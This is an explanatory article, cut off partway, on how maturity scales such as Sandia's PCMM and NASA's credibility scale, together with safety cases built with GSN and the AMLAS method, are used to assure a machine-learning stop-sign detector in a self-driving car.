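# Maturity scores and safety cases as grounds for trusting machine learning components

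## What are maturity scores and safety cases?

Engineers use maturity scores and safety cases to decide how far to rely on a part of a technical system. To score a model's maturity, an assessor compares the evidence behind it with a table of ordered grades, usually one topic at a time, and records the grade the evidence reaches. The table is called a maturity scale, each grade is a maturity level, and the levels a model receives across all topics form its maturity profile. A safety case is a developer's written argument, supported by evidence such as test reports, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

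Maturity scores come from software contracting and the American space programme, and safety cases come from British heavy industry. Both are older than modern machine learning, but engineers now apply them to components that learn their behaviour from data. These components differ from conventional software in a way that matters for any kind of assurance.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual method, supervised learning. Engineers collect pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is its label, such as "stop sign". They assume that some unknown function f gives the right label for every image, y = f(x), and use an algorithm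 to find a function h that approximates f. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of h to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the answers of h are from the correct ones. The engineers want h to generalise, which means it should also be right about images outside the training set. A single high-definition video frame holds more than six million values, so even a huge training set contains only a tiny fraction of the images a camera could produce.

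Conventional software assurance starts from a written specification. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the process for airliners under DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software. Developers refine system requirements into software requirements, then into more detailed specifications, and finally into executable code. Reviewers check each level against the one above it for anything missing, wrong or superfluous. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby reported that, as of 2015, investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software.

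For a learned component, the chain of documents lacks a detailed specification, and the data set takes its place. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what a stop sign looks like in every light and from every angle, which is the reason for using machine learning. A reviewer can still read the requirement and inspect the code that runs the calculation, but has no intermediate document against which to check the trained parameters. Testing does not make up for the missing specification. Conventional software also has too many paths to test them all, as Rushby notes, but its specification at least states what the untested paths should do.

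Paterson and colleagues conclude that established assurance methods do not apply to learned components, and that developers need new ones covering data collection and training. This seems right for the learned behaviour, but it is slightly too strong overall because ordinary methods still work for the code around the model.

### The stop-sign detector

A camera-based stop-sign detector in a self-driving car works in the same way as the road-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as their worked example. A camera sends video to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. The detector draws a box around each object in the frame and then labels its contents. The labels and positions go into an object database, which combines them with information from other sensors and tracks where everything is. A decision component reads the database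 and chooses an action, and control electronics apply the brakes. The detector has no direct control over the camera or the brakes.

If the sign detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it recognises a sign but puts it in the wrong place, the car may brake hard on a motorway for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving at the next exit. It may also mistake a stop sign for a give-way sign. The harm these errors cause depends on the rest of the car and on the road. Missing one sign in a thousand might be tolerable in a car that also has a reliable map of stop signs, but not in a car without one. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim about a learned component makes sense only for a particular system in a particular environment. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is supposed to work (roads, weather, speeds) its operational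 design domain.

### Maturity levels and where they came from

The terms "verification" and "validation" regularly cause confusion in this field because software engineers and simulation specialists define them differently (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007, *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*). For software engineers, verification means checking that a piece of work meets its specified requirements, and validation means showing that the product does its job where people will use it. For simulation specialists, verification means checking that a program correctly implements and solves the model its developers intended, and validation means determining how accurately that model represents the real world for its intended use.

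Suppose engineers run the detector on 20,000 labelled photographs that were not used in its training. A simulation specialist would probably call this validation, because it compares the model's output with reality, but Paterson and colleagues would call it verification, because it tests the model against its safety requirements. Machine learning engineers use "validation" in a third sense, since their "validation data" are the examples they use to choose between candidate models during development. Anyone who applies a score from one field in another needs to know which kind of test produced it.

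*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines a maturity level as "a well-defined evolutionary plateau" on the way to a mature process, and describes its five levels as an ordinal scale. The order of the levels is meaningful but the distances between them are not, so level 4 is above level 2 but cannot be called twice as good. The paper's own figures illustrate how the steps can differ, since an organisation may need several years to move from level 1 to level 2 and about two years for each later step.

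The first maturity scales graded organisations and technologies, and only later ones graded models. In 1979 the quality expert Philip Crosby published a grid of five stages through which a company adopts quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted it to software under Watts Humphrey, who then took it to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute began work on its own version in 1986 because the US government wanted a way to assess its software contractors. The next year it set out five levels in *Characterizing the Software Process*, and these became the Capability Maturity Model. Meanwhile, NASA had developed a scale for technologies. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s, running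 from a basic scientific principle to a product proven in operation. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, presented the scale as a consistent way to compare the maturity of different types of technology. Neither scale suited computer simulations. Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tried the existing approaches, found that users could not tell clearly what a grade meant, and proposed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). Zang, Barth and colleagues, in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, record that NASA began a standard for simulations in May 2005 as a result of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current edition is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), and NASA (2026) has since updated the accompanying handbook.

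These simulation scales deal with credibility, which is how far a model's results deserve belief for a stated use. NASA wanted people making critical decisions, such as whether to launch a shuttle, to know how credible their simulation results were. Credibility differs from adequacy, which is whether a model is accurate enough for its job. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left adequacy out of their scale and argued that people should judge it separately. A detector in the car could therefore earn a high level even if it misses one stop sign in five, as long as its developers had rigorously established that rate.

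### Safety cases and where they came from

A safety case directly addresses whether a system is safe enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives almost the same definition but says "acceptably safe", which is more accurate because no car is free of risk. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security.

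Rushby divides any such case into a claim, evidence, and an argument. The claim is a statement that the developer wants others to accept. Evidence consists of observations and measurements, such as test results or records of reviews. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. It usually has layers: lower-level claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the lowest ones. DO-178C and similar guidelines specify what the evidence must achieve but leave the argument unstated, whereas a safety case must include it. The argument will rarely amount to proof, because the evidence about any real system is incomplete, so readers must judge how strong the argument is.

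Safety cases grew out of British dissatisfaction with detailed safety rules. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces them to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rushby's longer history adds a turning point that no recent disaster prompted. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives the committee's two reasons: prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and they took so long to make that they were often out of date when they came into force. The Health and Safety at Work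 Act followed in 1974. After the Flixborough explosion killed 28 people that year, regulators drafted rules that would require hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. The offshore oil industry kept an older permit system until Piper Alpha, where 167 people died, and then adopted safety cases on the advice of Lord Cullen's inquiry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes operators made after Piper Alpha.

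Safety cases then spread to railways, defence, cars and some medical devices. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) still provides for contractors to produce them, within a policy of reducing risks to life until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving cars, requires a safety case for the whole product. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for learned components.

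Early safety cases were long prose documents. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit computers into such a narrative, and they began to require an explicit argument linking evidence to goals. Even so, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 (quoted by Rushby) that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument.

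Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a response to this problem. It came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) now defines it. GSN shows an argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold references to evidence, which it calls solutions. Further shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the strategy by which one claim breaks down into others. In words, a small fragment for the stop-sign detector might run as follows, with invented figures:

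- Claim: the detector reports stop signs reliably enough, and early enough, for the car to halt at the line.
- Context: city streets in daylight, at speeds of up to 50 km/h.
- Supporting claim: by the time the car is 50 metres away, the detector has found at least 999 of every 1,000 stop signs.
- Evidence: the report of a test on 20,000 stop signs that played no part in training.

Laying the argument out like this gives readers specific claims to challenge. A reviewer might ask why 999 in 1,000 is enough, whether the test signs resemble those in the city, or why no supporting claim covers signs that the detector finds but puts in the wrong place. The working group says that using GSN does not make an argument true.

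### Six failures

A detector can have a good maturity profile or a well-organized safety case and still send a car through a junction where it should have stopped. The practical test of either method is whether it reveals the following failures before that happens.

1. A wrong or missing requirement: the specification calls for detection at 30 metres, but on a wet road the car needs 50 to stop.
2. Unrepresentative data: the training and test images show few signs in snow or behind branches, and the car will pass many.
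3. A model that errs on inputs nobody tested: the detector handles clean signs and faded signs but fails on a faded sign at dusk.
4. Evidence that measures the wrong property: the test report gives average accuracy on single images, while safety depends on how early the detector first finds each sign.
5. A mismatch with the surrounding system: the detector finds the sign, but the object database is full and discards it before the decision component can use it.
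6. Conditions that change or that nobody imagined: the city introduces a new design of sign, or a lorry drives past with a picture of a stop sign on its side.

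## How does a maturity scale score a model?

A model's score on a maturity scale depends heavily on which topics, or elements, the scale covers and how its designers worded the levels, and also on whether anyone reduces the levels to a single rating. Sandia and NASA made different choices on these points, and NASA later reversed its decision about the single rating.

### Sandia's six elements

PCMM grades simulations that solve large sets of differential equations, for example to predict how a component behaves under heat or load. Oberkampf and colleagues divided the work behind such a simulation into six elements:

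- Representation and geometric fidelity: how closely the model follows the shape and make-up of the real system.
- Physics and material model fidelity: how far the model rests on physical laws and how far on fitting to data.
- Code verification: whether the program solves its equations correctly.
- Solution verification: how much numerical error, or human error in handling inputs and outputs, affects a particular result.
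- Model validation: how carefully the developers have compared the model's results with experiments.
- Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis: how thoroughly they have traced uncertainties through to the results and found out which inputs matter most.

Each element receives a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, little supports the model except the judgement and experience of the people who built it. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 some formal assessment, and level 3 formal assessment throughout. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. Oberkampf and colleagues consider level 0 suitable for early scoping studies. They reserve level 3 for cases such as certifying a system mainly on the basis of simulations, without complete tests of the real system.

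| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Major components present, with much simplification | Most components in detail, with little simplification | Geometry "as built", down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Some physics-based models, fitted to data from related systems | Physics-based models for all important processes, with significant fitting | Physics-based models throughout, with minimal fitting |
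| Code verification | Managed code, regular software tests, a few comparisons with known solutions | Tests of how fast some algorithms converge on known solutions | The same tests for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Rough estimate of numerical error; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Evidence that error is small for some results; independent check of inputs and outputs | Evidence that error is small for all important results; independent analysts reproduce key runs |
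| Validation | Accuracy figures for outputs or conditions not directly relevant to the use | Accuracy figures for some key outputs | Accuracy figures for all important outputs, in directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Uncertainties carried through the model without distinguishing their types | Random variation kept apart from lack of knowledge; sensitivity known for most parameters | Comprehensive treatment of both, with no significant assumptions |

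Levels 2 and 3 also require peer review, and at level 3 the reviewers must be independent. Oberkampf and colleagues' summary calls for an external review group at level 2, but their main text accepts an internal one. A model reviewed only internally could therefore get a 1 or a 2, depending on whether the assessor follows the summary or the main text.

A model that meets only some of the conditions for a level can receive a fractional score, such as 1.5 for getting halfway to level 2. The finished assessment is a list of six numbers, such as Oberkampf and colleagues' example, [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. They want people with detailed knowledge of each element to do the scoring, and on some projects the manager can do all of it. They give no credit for documentation because they think records show that evidence exists but don't measure its quality. This makes sense for an assessor inside the project,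 but an outsider has little except the records to go on.

One rule links the elements. The levels for validation and for uncertainty quantification can each be at most two above the lower of the two verification levels. For validation:

validation level ≤ min(code verification level, solution verification level) + 2

If code verification is at level 1 and solution verification is at level 0, validation can reach level 2 at most, however good the experiments were. This is because a comparison with experiment tests the equations, the program and the numerical approximation together. If the program has bugs, good agreement may come from errors that cancel, and poor agreement may have nothing to do with the physics. Similarly, if a bug lets copies of training images into the stop-sign detector's test set, a high test score is weak evidence that the detector will work on new images.

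Because the scale stops at 3, the rule has an effect only when the lower verification level is below 1. A simulation whose code has had almost no formal testing can still score 2 for validation, a level that Oberkampf and colleagues associate with high-consequence systems.

### Why accuracy is not part of the score

PCMM grades credibility but not adequacy, so a model at level 3 for validation may still be inaccurate. Oberkampf and colleagues leave adequacy out partly because they consider whether a model is accurate enough to be a project or design decision, not a feature of the modelling work. Their other reason is that accuracy requirements keep changing, depending on how much risk the decision maker will accept, how serious the failure of each part would be, what trade-offs the designers make between subsystems, and how much time and money remain. Oberkampf and colleagues also expect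 assessors to be more objective if they score the work without regard to the level the project needs.

They found that users often misread the scores anyway, taking a rise in maturity to mean that predictions had become more accurate. In their counterexample, analysts who had ignored uncertainty start to run their simulation many times with varying inputs, and discover that weld strength greatly affects the result. The last number in the profile rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows that they depend on the welds.

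Solution verification is a partial exception, because its higher levels require the numerical error to be small. Oberkampf and colleagues justify this by arguing that a comparison with experiment is hard to interpret when the result mixes physics with numerical error. A model can still agree poorly with experiment and keep its validation level.

After scoring the model, the project team uses the same table to set the level it needs for each element. In the example, the required levels are [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The model meets two of them and falls three levels short on uncertainty quantification. Because scoring is separate from setting the required levels, people can compare profiles from different projects.

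### NASA's Credibility Assessment Scale

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer asked for a standard way to assess the credibility of simulations used in critical decisions. The agency included one, the Credibility Assessment Scale, in its 2008 standard. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the scale. It has eight factors, each with levels from 0 ("insufficient evidence") to 4.

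Along with the scores, a project had to give the decision maker its best estimate, a statement of the estimate's uncertainty, and any caveats, such as use of the model in violation of its assumptions. The decision maker then formed a personal view of how credible the result was. Blattnig, Green and colleagues, in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, proposed a different scale for the same standard but also left this judgment to the decision maker. They argue that decision makers may reasonably differ over how far to trust the same result, so a scale can measure only how rigorous the work behind it was. They also expect that less rigorous work will occasionally produce a result closer to the truth than more rigorous work does.

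The levels for validation show how NASA's approach worked. At level 1, the model's concepts and equations agree with textbook cases. At level 2, its results agree with experiments, or with a more detailed simulation, on simple problems that isolate one or more of the relevant physical effects. At level 3, they agree with experiments on something close to the real system, and at level 4, with measurements of the real system in its real environment. For the stop-sign detector, level 4 would need footage from the car's own camera on the streets where the car will drive.

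In these definitions, agreement means that the model has passed acceptance criteria set by the project together with NASA's technical authority. PCMM does not require this, so a detector known to miss one stop sign in five can still reach PCMM's top level for validation. On NASA's scale, the same detector could get past level 1 only if the project had decided that such results were acceptable. NASA's validation level therefore depends partly on a judgement of what is adequate, and two projects with different criteria could give the same test results different levels.

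Five of the eight factors combined a score for evidence with a score for technical review. If w is the weight of the review, the formula was:

factor score = (1 − w) × evidence score + w × review score, where w is at most 0.3

The cap kept a good review from making up for missing evidence. With no evidence and a perfect review, a factor could score at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

Babula and colleagues tried the scale on a model that predicts how the James Webb Space Telescope's structure vibrates in orbit, where spinning wheels and cooling equipment could shake it enough to blur its images. Engineers built the model in NASTRAN, a commercial structural analysis program, with about 200,000 grid points and elements. The whole observatory was too large to test on the ground. Babula and colleagues assessed the model in 2008 but scored it as it would stand just before launch, assuming that every planned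 test and review went well. They gave technical review the maximum weight of 0.3.

| Factor | What it covers | Evidence | Review | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Correct implementation and numerical error | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Validation | Agreement with reference data | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Input pedigree | Quality of the current input data | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Results uncertainty | How well analysts know the uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
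| Results robustness | How well analysts know the sensitivities | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Use history | Earlier successful use | – | – | 4.0 |
| Management | Control of the modelling process | – | – | 3.0 |
| People qualifications | Training and experience of the team | – | – | 4.0 |

The eight scores average 2.9, but the standard took the lowest as the overall score, so the model received 1.3. That score was for verification, where level 2 required evidence of software tests on key features of the program. Babula and colleagues assume that NASTRAN's vendor had such evidence, though the telescope team had not asked for it, and note that a vendor might refuse to release it. The same program scored 4, the top level, for use history. Its accurate predictions for numerous space missions justified a 3, and the project claimed a 4, meant for a de facto standard, because of the program's history of use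 in space applications and NASA's part in developing it. Babula and colleagues call this a "catch 22" and recommend that later versions of the standard deal with it.

Other scores required judgement. The validation score of 3 relies partly on vibration tests at room temperature, although the tested parts of the telescope work at extremely low temperatures. The engineers planned to correct for the difference with tests of material samples and one cold test of a smaller structure. A stricter assessor could have given a 2, and Babula and colleagues say that level 3 is arguable.

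### What NASA changed in 2016 and 2024

In the 2016 revision, known as 7009A, NASA dropped the overall score, and projects instead reported a separate level for each factor. NASA also removed the weights for technical review and ended partial credit, so a model had to meet all the conditions for a level or stay at the one below. NASA explained that the levels are "ordinal only" and should not be used in arithmetic. Nor are levels on different factors meant to be compared, except that 0 always means insufficient evidence and 4 always means the best possible assessment.

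NASA also removed people qualifications from the list of factors and added data pedigree. Data pedigree covers the origin and quality of all the data used to build the model, whereas input pedigree covers the data that users feed into the finished model. NASA made some of the vaguer wording more exact, too. For results robustness, knowing the sensitivity to "few" parameters now meant less than about 20% of them, "many" meant 20 to 50%, and "most" meant more than half.

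The 2024 revision, 7009B, splits the assessment in two. NASA now has developers grade a model's capability when they release it, on five factors: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review and management. Users grade their results separately, on six factors:

- how well the proposed use matches the permitted and previous uses
- input pedigree
- uncertainty
- robustness
- technical review
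- management

The first of these is especially relevant to reused models. Its top level requires the new use to be nearly identical to earlier ones and within the conditions in which the developers validated the model. If another company fitted a stop-sign detector from a car in Arizona to a car in Norway, the detector could keep its capability levels but would start again near the bottom on this factor.

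In the 2008 standard, technical review could raise or lower five other scores. The 2024 standard makes it a separate factor, and its top level requires independent reviewers to grade the other factors themselves and reproduce the outcomes. Neither standard has an overall score. The 2024 standard lets projects replace the numbers with other labels, which would make the levels harder to average, and NASA advises projects against combining the levels whatever labels they use.

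### Rewriting the elements for learned components

As it stands, PCMM does not work for a learned component. Oberkampf and colleagues put a model at level 0 for physics if it is "fully empirical", which they define as resting entirely on statistical fits of experimental data. This fairly describes a neural network trained on photographs. The stop-sign detector would stay at level 0 on this element however well its developers tested it. Much of the solution verification element would not apply, because the detector does not approximate the solution of a differential equation.

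Sandia's own revisions to the scale were meant to improve the assessment of ordinary simulations, but they all suit learned components too, because data shapes their behaviour as equations shape a simulation's. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) report in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* that the second version added detail to the six elements and the third put more emphasis on the quality of evidence. Because assessments still varied too much in approach and rigour, the fourth version reorganised the elements into nine. One new element grades the experimental data used to calibrate the model, and another grades the data used to validate it. A further element covers how completely the customer has specified what the simulation is for. The physics element became part of validation.

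NASA (2026) goes further in the handbook that accompanies its standard, which now has guidance on AI models. For such a model, assessors should look at where the training data came from, what choices the developers made in building and training the network, and how it performs on validation data independent of the training data. The handbook describes data curation as perhaps the most significant part of the evidence and lists four things that developers might show:

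1. They had enough training data to fit every parameter of the model with the confidence the application needs.
2. The data covered abnormal circumstances as well as normal ones.
3. They looked for coincidental patterns in the data.
4. They checked that the data was not "too clean", which would leave the model unable to cope with noisy inputs in the real world.

The last three apply directly to the stop-sign detector. Developers can count the images with snow or glare, check whether the detector has learned to recognise the typical street corner instead of the sign, and add photographs from a dirty lens. The first is hard to apply as written, because image networks often perform well on new images even when they have more adjustable parameters than training images. The number of images per parameter is therefore a poor guide to whether there is enough training data, and results on independent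 images are better evidence.

NASA treats the design of the network as evidence for verification. A network that is too simple cannot represent the real system's behaviour, and one that is too complex may pick up coincidences in the data. The handbook also warns that assessors may be unable to examine some models. Even developers of "open" models often release the trained parameters but not the training data. A carmaker that builds its detector on such a model could struggle to get beyond the lowest levels for data pedigree, because level 2 requires most of the data to be known and traceable to formal documentation.

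This guidance applies to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. A detector reports what is in front of a camera, so using the scale for it goes beyond NASA's purpose. The table below extends PCMM similarly. Its right-hand column is illustrative and does not come from Sandia or NASA.

| PCMM element | Possible counterpart for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Origin of the training images, and how well they cover the intended streets, weather and distances |
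| Physics and materials | Reasons for the choice of network and training method |
| Code verification | Tests of the software that trains and runs the detector |
| Solution verification | Checks for wrong labels, and for whether repeated training gives similar detectors |
| Validation | Tests on independent images from the intended streets |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Measured effects of light, angle and dirt, and checks that the detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right |

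The levels need new wording too. For validation, a detector might be at level 0 if its developers have only watched it work in a demonstration, and at level 1 if they have measured its accuracy on a public set of photographs from another country. Level 2 could require tests on images from the right city that cover some of the important conditions. Level 3 could require tests in all the important conditions and at the distances where the car must start to brake, plus an estimate of how many test labels are wrong. At PCMM's top level, most predictions for tests of complete systems should be "blind". The equivalent here would be a test set that the developers have never seen.

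### Combining the levels into one rating

Early drafts of NASA's 2008 standard combined the factor scores in a weighted average. Babula and colleagues report that the agency's Engineering Management Board switched to the lowest factor score during its final review, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The two methods can rank the same pair of models differently.

Suppose a carmaker scores two candidate detectors on the six rewritten elements, in the order of the table above. The scores are invented for illustration.

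- Detector A: [3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0]
- Detector B: [2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2]

The developers of detector A did thorough work on almost everything, but they never examined how light or angle affect the detector, or whether its stated confidence is reliable. The developers of detector B did reasonable work on most elements and were weakest at checking labels and training. Detector A ranks higher by average score (2.3 against 1.8), but B ranks higher by minimum score (1 against 0).

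The average also depends on how the levels are numbered. The levels are ordinal, so any other set of rising numbers would serve as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3. An assessor who believed that the first informal checks on a detector remove most of the doubt about it, and that each later level removes less, might number the levels 0, 6, 9 and 10. The averages would then be 8.2 for A and 8.5 for B, even though the evidence and the detectors' levels had not changed.

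| Method | Detector A | Detector B | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, levels numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | A |
| Average, levels numbered 0, 6, 9, 10 | 8.2 | 8.5 | B |
| Minimum, levels numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | B |

Averaging the scores is valid only if the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3, and each step is worth the same on every element. Nothing in the definitions supports this. Fractional scores have the same weakness, since a score of 1.5 assumes a known distance between 1 and 2. NASA's 2008 formula for technical review also multiplied and added levels.

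The minimum does not depend on the steps between levels being equal, since renumbering the levels without reordering them does not change which detector has the lower minimum. But the minimum leaves out almost everything else in the profile. A third detector with no evidence for any of the six elements would score 0 on each, and its minimum would equal detector A's. If detector A's developers improved their work on every element except the weakest, its overall score would not change.

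Taking the minimum also assumes that scores can be compared across elements, for example that a 1 for code verification represents weaker evidence than a 2 for validation. NASA's 2016 revision rules out such comparisons for most levels.

Blattnig and colleagues, writing about a different scale, give a possible justification for using the minimum. They selected only categories with potential "show-stopping" problems, where a low score would undermine the result however high the other scores were. If every element is like this, the weakest one does set the limit. But elements may not always be like this. The telescope model's lowest score reflected missing test records for a program with a long and successful history, which is itself some evidence that the program works. One kind of evidence can therefore partly make up for the lack of another.

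The full profile does not rank detectors A and B. A has the higher level on four elements, B on one, and they tie on the other. The carmaker's choice depends on how the car would use the detector, which a single rating would hide. If the decision component brakes only when the detector reports high confidence, detector A's 0 is a serious gap, because nobody knows whether that confidence is reliable. If the car ignores the confidence figure and also has a reliable map of stop signs, detector A's better testing may matter more than that gap.

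Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against aggregate scores. They consider the six elements too different to combine, and compare averaging them to finding the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. Because they expect managers to demand a summary, they propose a fallback of always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. For an invented system of four subsystems, with 24 scores in all, these are [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The low minimum is meant to prompt the decision maker to look for the cause.

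This is a reasonable compromise for 24 scores, although the middle number still depends on the assumption of equal steps. It is less useful for a single component such as Detector A, which would be [0, 2.3, 3]. A reader could tell from this that something is missing, but not that it is uncertainty and sensitivity. Blattnig and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can grasp five to nine separate judgements at a time. PCMM's original six elements fall within that range, as does each of the two lists in NASA's current standard, taken separately.

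## How does AMLAS argue that a learned component is safe?

Developers who follow AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, have to argue that their evidence is good enough for a particular use. A maturity profile records how good the evidence is but leaves that judgement to the decision maker. Under AMLAS, developers start from the hazards of the whole system, work down to requirements that engineers can test a model against, and collect evidence at six stages of development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version. Paterson and colleagues published an updated account in 2025, mainly changing the last stage.

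| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of a check on them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
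| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team made them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Test results; a justification of the test data | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
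| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, environment and hardware | A log of assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

The team does this work alongside development and often returns to earlier stages. If the detector fails in fog at stage 5, for instance, the team may have to collect more foggy images or reconsider the requirement.

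### Argument patterns

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a template for one part of the safety case. The patterns are GSN diagrams with blanks in curly brackets. The main claim begins as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the stop-sign detector, engineers would fill in the component's name and attach the documents that define the requirements, the car and the roads. Other blanks take evidence, such as a test report. Symbols on the diagram show reviewers which blanks are still empty and which claims still lack support. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio that assembles the safety case as the team adds documents.

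The patterns also specify how the evidence is related. The claim that the model meets its requirements is based on the verification results from stage 5. The arguments about data and training support that claim indirectly, by giving reasons for confidence in the material behind it. Careful training therefore strengthens the case, but developers cannot substitute it for testing a requirement.

Templates save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that templates can be dangerous when a team reuses an argument that does not fit its project.

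### Stages 1 and 2: from a hazard to a measurable requirement

The main hazard is that the car fails to halt at a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues first consider how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance then gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The detector has many chances to find each sign because every video frame is a new image, so the engineers also work out how many frames the decision component needs. Finally, the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions determine how far away it must find the sign. The result is three safety requirements:

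- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 170 frames over the last 80 metres, so SR1 allows about nine misses per sign if the misses are evenly spread. SR2 permits a false stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision component requires matching detections in several frames before it brakes.

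The pattern for this stage includes the explicit assumption that the system's engineers have identified the right safety requirements. If they missed a hazard, the detector's safety case can be complete and still not cover it.

Stage 2 is necessary because the detector only draws boxes on an image and does not measure anything in metres. Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into one, MLR1, which requires the detector's mean average precision for stop signs to be at least 0.90. This score combines precision (the share of reported signs that are real) with recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds). A report counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box closely enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. MLR2 extends MLR1 to specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage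 to the sign.

The team must then show that the translation is valid, through expert review or by simulating a car whose detector meets the new requirements. This is difficult because a box can closely overlap the true one and still give the wrong distance. Suppose the detector draws a box inside the true one that is 5% too narrow and 5% too short. The overlap is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which most tests would count as correct. But if the car judges distance by the size of the box, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at about 84 metres, well outside the limit in SR3. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that boxes too poor for MLR1 also break SR3. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that boxes that break SR3 also fail under MLR1.

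### Stage 3: requirements for the data

Since the data take the place of a detailed specification, the team also writes requirements for four properties of the data. The table gives the requirements from Paterson and colleagues' example, which is set on UK roads, and what the imagined team reports about its data.

| Property | Requirement | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the intended use | Images represent those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads | A different camera took the images, with comparable performance and the same resolution. The images come from Germany, so the team must remove those with irrelevant signs |
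| Accuracy: the labels are right | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and the team checked a random sample |
| Balance: each class has enough examples | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Completeness: the data cover the listed conditions | Images for every viable combination of conditions in MLR2 | Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

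The German images show that data can meet a written requirement and still be unrepresentative. After the team removes the foreign signs, most of the remaining signs will still be on the right-hand side of the road, whereas British signs are mostly on the left. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse the word "STOP". A reviewer could raise this objection because the safety case records where the images came from.

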